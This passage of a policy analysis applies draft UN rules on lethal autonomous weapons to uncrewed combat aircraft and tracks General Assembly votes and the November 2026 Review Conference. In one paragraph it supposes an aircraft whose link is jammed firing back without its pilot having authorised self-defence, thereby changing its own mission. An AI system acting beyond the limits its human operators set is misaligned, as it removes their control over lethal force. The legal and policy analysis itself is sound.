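Case (b) closely matches the chair's example of a specific group, so a CCA that can attack only assigned formations stays outside the characterisation. If the aircraft can do more, the two parts of paragraph 25 conflict, because the opening sentence describes what a weapon can do and the exclusion describes how people use it. The chair asked states to read them together. The capability test in the opening sentence seems stronger, but a government could reasonably argue that this reading makes the exclusion almost useless for flexible aircraft.

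Ireland's concern also applies here. If the CCA loses track of the formation behind a mountain and finds four aircraft ten minutes later, they may not be the same four. Whatever the classification, IHL requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that they are attacking a military target, so the software should confirm the match or ask the pilot again.

Case (c) is the clearest example of LAWS, because the pilot defines a class and the software picks targets within it. The adopted text does not forbid the mission. The pilot has limited the area, the time and the type of target, the kinds of limits the earlier drafts listed as ways of exercising control. The word "hostile" is difficult to apply. Software can recognise a model of fighter from its radar signature, but Russia and Ukraine both fly the Su-27, so the model alone does not show whose side an aircraft is on. Commanders would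 have to know how well the software distinguishes enemy aircraft from friendly and neutral ones, and keep the CCA out of airspace where it cannot tell them apart.

Under the July draft, the air force would also have been expected to limit how many attacks the CCA makes by itself. Losing that limit matters less for a CCA than for a large swarm, because the number of missiles the aircraft can carry already limits its attacks.

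Case (d) depends on what the pilot authorised before the link failed. A CCA that can choose and shoot at its attacker was already a LAWS when it took off, so losing the link changes how people can control it but not its classification. If the pilot's orders allowed it to defend itself, firing back stays within the mission parameters. Turkey stated for the record that paragraph 36(d) does not preclude autonomous functions within parameters that a human has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". If the orders did not allow self-defence, a CCA that fired back would be changing its own mission, which the July draft ruled out. Whether the adopted report also rules this out depends on whether, and in what form, it kept that rule.

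The jammed link also prevents the pilot from calling off the attack. The December text accepted a built-in mechanism, such as self-deactivation, as an alternative to remote deactivation. An air force could meet that standard with a CCA that stops attacking and flies home after a set time without contact. Nobody is on board, so the reason for letting the CCA shoot back is to save the aircraft itself or to protect a crewed fighter nearby, and protecting the fighter is a considerably stronger reason. A defensive mode that could engage only incoming missiles would raise fewer problems. If that were the CCA's only autonomous mode, the aircraft would arguably fall outside the characterisation, because it could not kill anyone autonomously.

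### The Red Cross's two additions

The ICRC supported the July draft as a basis for negotiations but wanted any binding treaty to go further than existing IHL. It proposed a ban on developing or using LAWS that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. It also wanted to restrict the use of LAWS to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. The December text had included a similar restriction, but the July draft did not.

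The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without significant risk to civilians or to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also warns that police forces, armed groups and criminals could acquire such weapons. Its restriction on objects has a different rationale. A tank remains a military target wherever it goes, but a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying commuters by the time a weapon detects it.

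Neither addition would prevent any of the four missions. An enemy fighter is a military objective by nature, and the CCA's software looks for an aircraft, even if a person is inside. The ban on targeting people therefore protects infantry but not a pilot in a cockpit. ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a blog post of 3 December, argued again for a ban on anti-personnel systems.

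In ground attack, one of the later roles planned for CCAs, the aircraft could still search for tanks or air-defence radars by itself, but not for soldiers. It could not attack a bridge, or a civilian airport that enemy fighters were using, because these become military objectives through their location, purpose or use.

If a CCA counts as LAWS whenever its software could choose targets, as the chair reads paragraph 25, the restriction on objects would forbid it to bomb that bridge even when a pilot had personally selected the target and approved the attack. A crewed fighter could lawfully carry out the same strike. Negotiators could avoid this by applying the restriction only when the software chooses the target. Otherwise air forces would have a reason to keep autonomous targeting off any CCA they also want to use against bridges and airfields.

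## The General Assembly votes and the Review Conference of November 2026

Most governments want to turn the draft rules of September 2026 into a treaty. Large majorities have backed work on the issue in four votes at the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The CCW's Review Conference could have opened negotiations on a binding protocol in November 2026, but only by consensus, and Russia and the United States were among those opposed.

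### Four resolutions

General Assembly resolutions on disarmament are recommendations and do not bind the states that vote for them, so none of these votes changes what an air force may do with a CCA. The votes still matter because the Assembly can open treaty negotiations without consensus, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. States vote on each resolution twice, in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and some weeks later in the full Assembly.

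| Year | Main request | First Committee (yes–no–abstain) | Full Assembly | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report from the Secretary-General that collects views on the weapons | 164–5–8 | 152 in favour | Almost certainly yes |
| 2024 | Consultations in New York, open to all states | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Almost certainly yes |
| 2025 | Completion of the set of elements in Geneva, "with a view to future negotiations" | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | No |

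The committee approved the first resolution on 1 November 2023. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* lists Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia as voting against it, and China, Israel and Turkey among those abstaining. The United States is on neither list, so it either voted yes or missed the vote.

Austria put forward the 2024 resolution with 27 co-sponsors, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). The resolution requested consultations in New York, which let UN members that have never joined the CCW take part. The United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* lists only Belarus, North Korea and Russia as voting against the resolution in the full Assembly. The United States is not among those three, or among the 15 abstainers listed in the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Resolution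 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

In 2025 the United States voted against the UN General Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia as also voting against it on 1 December. The fairly mild text affirms that international law applies to autonomous weapons and even acknowledges that new technologies could "help to better protect civilians in conflict in certain circumstances".

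The clearest American explanation from that session concerns the separate resolution on military AI, which the United States also opposed. In its *Explanation of vote*, the US delegation said the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It called the United States the "gold standard" for military AI and said the US military was the first to issue a policy on autonomy in weapon systems (Directive 3000.09). The delegation still welcomed talks with other nations, but outside the UN.

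That reasoning fits the autonomous weapons resolution less well. The resolution creates no new UN body and leaves the work to the CCW, where the United States can block any decision. The words "with a view to future negotiations" were probably a greater problem for a government that did not want a treaty.

Small changes in the totals mean little, because they depend partly on which states are present to vote. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* attributes the rise from 161 to 166 yes votes in 2024 to five states, including Botswana and Grenada, that had not voted yes in committee. Changes by individual countries are more informative. India voted no in 2023, abstained in 2024 and did neither in 2025. Ukraine, Romania and the three Baltic states abstained in 2024 but not in 2025, while Poland abstained both times. Israel moved from abstaining to voting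 no.

In October 2026, 163 states supported the latest resolution in committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That number does not show whether the United States voted no again.

### The arguments, applied to air combat

The United States still argues against a treaty on the grounds that existing IHL is enough and that autonomy can make attacks more accurate. Russia makes a similar claim about accuracy. Its delegate argues that AI in weapons can reduce "the likelihood of errors and miscalculation" and that other states exaggerate the risks, according to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). AsiaOne's *UN-backed talks consider possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that, just before the Review Conference, the Russian foreign ministry called it "premature"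 to say that the time had come for restrictions or prohibitions.

Treaty supporters reply that IHL requires attackers to achieve certain results but doesn't specify what a human must do. An attacker has to distinguish a fighter from an airliner, but no rule states whether a person must look at the target, approve the shot or be able to call it off. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to ban systems whose functioning and effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that he would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, "whether by design or in practice". Others object on moral grounds. According to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Egypt's delegate told the committee in 2023 that an algorithm must not be in full control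 of decisions to kill or harm humans.

Both sides argue mainly about civilians, but few civilians are present when military aircraft fight each other. This supports the American claim that existing law is enough, since an enemy fighter is a lawful target and a missile fired at it is unlikely to hit anyone else. It also weakens the American claim about accuracy, because there is less civilian harm for autonomy to prevent.

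Misidentification is the main exception. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Better software might have prevented that, which supports the American position. But during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, highly automated US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. IHL does little about friendly fire because it mainly protects civilians and people who are out of the fight. Air forces already have strong reasons to prevent friendly fire, so a treaty would add less here.

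Speed is the better military argument for autonomy in the air. A CCA may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile, and a pilot who is busy flying another aircraft could easily be too slow. In a long-range attack, the pilot usually has time to assign the targets, unless jamming has cut the data link. A medium-range missile can take around a minute to reach a distant target, and the pilot will often have been watching the enemy formation for longer than that. Speed is therefore a much stronger reason to let the software defend the aircraft than to let it choose whom to attack.

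The supporters' point about undefined human control holds in air combat too. IHL does not specify whether a pilot who clears a CCA to attack any hostile fighter in a block of airspace is sufficiently involved. A treaty could define this without requiring approval of each shot, and the Geneva draft does roughly that. The moral objection is harder to meet with better testing, because it applies to killing enemy pilots as much as civilians. But it assumes that a machine's choice to kill a lawful target is worse than a person's, a view many militaries reject.

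Türk's ban on targeting people could in theory go further than the Red Cross proposal, which would let a CCA attack crewed fighters, because a system that attacks a crewed fighter arguably targets its pilot "in practice". Türk more likely meant weapons that are nominally aimed at vehicles or equipment but end up being used against people. Negotiators who adopted the phrase "in practice" would need to say which meaning they intended.

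The risk of escalation may be the supporters' best argument on CCAs. The 2025 resolution warns of miscalculation and of a lower threshold for conflict. Armed aircraft from rival countries meet regularly in peacetime, over the Baltic and the South China Sea for example, and a CCA that misread a close pass as an attack could start the fighting. The IHL rules on attacks apply once there is an armed conflict, so they are poorly suited to preventing one. But a government may find the loss of an uncrewed aircraft easier to tolerate than the loss of a crewed one. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019. Limits on when a CCA may fire in peacetime would address the risk of escalation more directly than a general rule on human control, and governments could agree on them separately.

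### The Review Conference

In September 2025, 42 states jointly declared themselves ready to begin negotiations on the basis of the rolling text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that, in a video message to the conference, he asked for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

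The conference opened on 16 November under a Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

Governments disagreed about whether an agreement should be binding and how long negotiations should take. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed completing negotiations on a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. Another proposal allowed until 2028. The United States had suggested a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

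About 100 states backed binding rules within a short time, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that support a binding instrument, but the CCW has only 128 parties, so that count must include some countries that had no vote in Geneva.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed how the wording changed over the week:

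| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing IHL, with further rules "where appropriate" |
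| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", and no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

The 2:00 version no longer included a promise of a binding treaty, but Russia still refused it, reportedly because of the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The second objection is odd because the full name of the CCW begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

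Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty. The drafting took place behind closed doors, so his account of who objected to what rests partly on what delegates told others. But news agencies agree on the main points, reporting that the United States opposed a binding mandate and that Russia did the most to weaken the final text. It is less clear whether the United States would have accepted the 2:00 version if Russia had.

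Before dawn on 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explained that the resulting rules could be legally binding or optional. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate". The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed a significant step forward, in a statement that Ziegler reprinted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

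The new mandate goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate, which required only elements of an instrument. The experts must now draft the instrument itself, and a protocol remains possible. But any party can still block the result in 2028, and governments have not settled the question that divided them all week. If the experts use the whole period, the US Air Force will have been buying production CCAs for about two years by the time any new text is ready.

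Supporters could also leave the CCW and negotiate through the General Assembly, where Russia and the United States would have no veto. Løvold argues that states serious about a treaty now have to work outside the CCW. The nuclear ban treaty was negotiated through the General Assembly, and by October 2025 it had 74 parties, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined. If a treaty on autonomous weapons followed the same course, most of the countries that build CCA-type aircraft would probably stay out, at least at first.

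### The American and Chinese statements

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen the same month. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reported that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

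These statements matter because China is developing CCA-type aircraft and has not endorsed the Political Declaration. But they would restrict a CCA very little. A pilot who sends the aircraft out with orders to attack any enemy fighter in an area is "involved" in the decision, even if the software picks the target. "Human control" sounds stricter, but governments have given it many different meanings in the Geneva talks. The United States may also be unwilling to put such a commitment in writing at the UN, since in December 2025 it voted against a General Assembly resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems that use AI.

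### A protocol without the United States

A binding protocol could affect CCA even if the United States declined to join, because allies that joined would have to follow it. The size of the effect would depend on the protocol's wording.

The first effect would be on an ally's own aircraft. Suppose the Netherlands, which has taken a first step towards joining the US programme, bought CCAs and ratified a protocol that required a human to select each target. It could keep the American airframe and install mission autonomy software that lets the aircraft attack only targets a pilot has chosen. Because the software is separate from the airframe, this would be much cheaper than designing a different aircraft. But the Dutch and American versions would then behave differently in the same battle, and commanders would have to plan for the difference.

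Joint operations raise a harder problem when people from one country direct another country's aircraft. A Dutch pilot could be asked to take control of an American CCA after the pilot directing it was shot down, and would still be bound by Dutch law. The 2008 convention on cluster munitions addressed a similar problem. It allows its members to take part in military operations with countries that still use the weapons, although their own forces may not use them. A clause like that would let allied forces fly alongside American CCAs, but it probably would not let them order a CCA to carry out a mission the protocol forbade.

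The details of a protocol would also affect where CCAs could be based. They have to operate within reach of the fighting, so in a war in Europe or Asia many would probably fly from allied territory. A protocol that only regulated its members' own use would not stop a member from hosting them, but one that also forbade assisting with banned uses could oblige the host to ask what software the aircraft carried and what missions they would fly. The United States might be reluctant to answer, since it discloses little about either even at home.

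The protocol's effect on exports would depend mainly on whether it covers transfers. The Geneva group dropped a provision on transferring unlawful LAWS in September 2026, so negotiators would have to restore it. If they did, companies in member states might be unable to supply parts or software for a version of the aircraft that the protocol prohibited. American manufacturers would also have a commercial reason to offer allied buyers a compliant version. The US Air Force could ignore that version, or find it useful for missions on which it wanted tighter control anyway.

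All of this assumes that important allies would join. Belgium is the only NATO member among the seven states that proposed negotiations, and Poland abstained on the Assembly's resolutions in 2024 and 2025. Countries that feel most threatened by Russia may hesitate to accept limits that Russia refuses. They would also have to weigh any new rule against the convenience of using the same aircraft and software as the United States. They could accept a protocol close to the September draft fairly easily, because it would permit most air-combat missions. A stricter protocol would change allies' use of CCAs more, but fewer allies would be likely to join.
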